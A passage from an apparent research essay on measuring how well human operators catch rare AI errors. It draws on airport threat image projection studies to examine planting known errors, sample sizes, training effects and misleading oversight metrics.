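With three displays and two levels of load, the researchers would need 288 people for the higher error rate and 594 for the lower one. Those 594 people would work about 2,000 hours in total. To show that a display's benefit differs by ten percentage points between light and heavy loads, the researchers would need roughly twice as many people in each condition, because that estimate combines the random variation of four groups instead of two.

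The study could use fewer people if each judged more cases, but the correction would grow and the total number of cases would rise. If each person judged 25 wrong recommendations at a 1% error rate, 48 people per condition would be enough, but each would have to judge 2,500 cases, which would take more than 17 hours.

Even 17 hours is short compared with months of supervising a system that hardly ever fails. An organisation that already reviews thousands of AI outputs a week has a better chance of studying rare errors than a laboratory, but it first has to know which outputs are wrong.

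### Planting known errors in ordinary work

Airports solve this problem with threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of some passengers' bags, usually between 1% and 4% of them. A security officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a planted image. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without it. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) explains that officers also get a message when they fail to respond to a planted image in time.

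The planted images let airports measure how well officers detect threats that they would otherwise almost never see. In the European Union, officers who score below a minimum must get extra training. The images also make officers see threats more often, which should make them less likely to miss one.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether officers' scores on planted images predict how well they detect real prohibited items. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images seen by 728 officers at one European airport over four years, and 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. An officer whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test. But officers caught a larger share of the planted images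 than of the real items, so an officer who finds 90% of planted threats will probably find fewer than 90% of real ones.

With about 100 planted images per officer, reliability was 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. Buser and colleagues consider this enough for comparing groups but not for making decisions about individuals. If 2% of the 200 AI outputs an operator reviews each day are planted errors, the operator would need 25 working days to see 100 of them.

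The airport data also suggest that the assumed ρ of 0.1 may be too high, because a reliability of 0.7 from 100 images implies a ρ of only about 0.02. With that value, the part of the study with a 25% error rate would need 21 people per condition instead of 48. However, airport officers are selected and trained, so they may differ less from one another than other operators do.

Researchers have also used planted images to study how workload affects threat detection. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which officers with a high workload began to detect fewer planted items after ten minutes. Their detection rate fell by 2% and then declined faster as the shift went on. If the bags were also different at busy times, workload may not fully explain the decline.

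An organisation could use the same method to compare explanations. It would assign displays to operators at random, plant the same wrong outputs for everyone and compare how many each group rejected. Software would have to block every planted output, even if the operator accepted it, so that an invented drug dose, for example, could never reach a patient.

### Does planting errors help people find real ones?

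Becker and colleagues note that threat detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that didn't, and that officers found the work more engaging. Their own experiments were more controlled but used a much simpler task. Students looked for a T among L-like shapes, and in some experiments also for an O among Qs. Each target letter appeared in one in ten ordinary displays.

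Adding displays that were certain to contain a target helped the students find more of the targets in the ordinary displays. In the last experiment, with 81 students, the detection rate rose from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 2%, so the students had not started reporting targets everywhere.

But students improved only at finding the letter the researchers had added. When every added display contained a T, they found more Ts but no more Os, and when every one contained an O, the reverse was true. Eye tracking in another experiment may explain this. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had met most often in the added displays, and they did not inspect more of each display.

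In AI supervision, planting one kind of error could therefore train operators to look for that kind. If an organisation plants only wrong drug doses, its doctors may become good at spotting wrong doses but no better at noticing that the AI has overlooked an allergy. They might even get worse at noticing the allergy if they stop checking after they look at the dose. How far these results apply to complex work is uncertain, since people may be able to learn a broad category such as "weapon" or "missing fact".

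Planted errors can also be too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images from their own airport. They considered 34% unrealistic because the object was in an impossible position or one no attacker would have chosen, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats planted on loose items in trays but only 8% of those in bags. Officers who learn to spot such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

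An organisation that supervises an AI could avoid some of these flaws by planting the system's own past mistakes. But it can only use mistakes that somebody noticed, which were probably easier to catch than the ones everyone missed. It would also have to replace them regularly. Buser and colleagues found that detection rates at the airport they studied rose over the four years, but they could not tell whether the officers had improved or had learned to recognise the images.

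Planted errors can also mislead operators after they respond. An airport officer who learns that a bag contains no planted image may wrongly assume that it contains no threat. An operator who has just caught a planted error may check the AI's genuine output less carefully when it replaces the planted one. Planting also changes how often operators see errors. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and the organisation plants errors in another 3% of outputs, operators see errors about four times as often as they otherwise would, so their catch rate is weak evidence of how they would perform if the planting stopped.

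### Results that should not count as better oversight

An explanation improves oversight only if it helps operators reject more wrong outputs without rejecting too many right ones, in a test where the AI errs about as often as it will at work. Lower workload, higher trust, higher overall accuracy and higher sensitivity (d′) are easier to obtain, but each can occur without operators catching any more errors. More checks don't help either if they cannot reveal the error.

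A higher correct rejection rate can also mislead if it is the only measure. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an automated aid when ice formed on their aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's current confidence were less likely to follow its bad advice, but many said they disagreed whenever its confidence was low. This worked fairly well because low-confidence advice was wrong three times out of four, but it also meant rejecting the quarter that was right. If the researchers had recorded only rejected errors, these pilots would have appeared to be checking the advice carefully.
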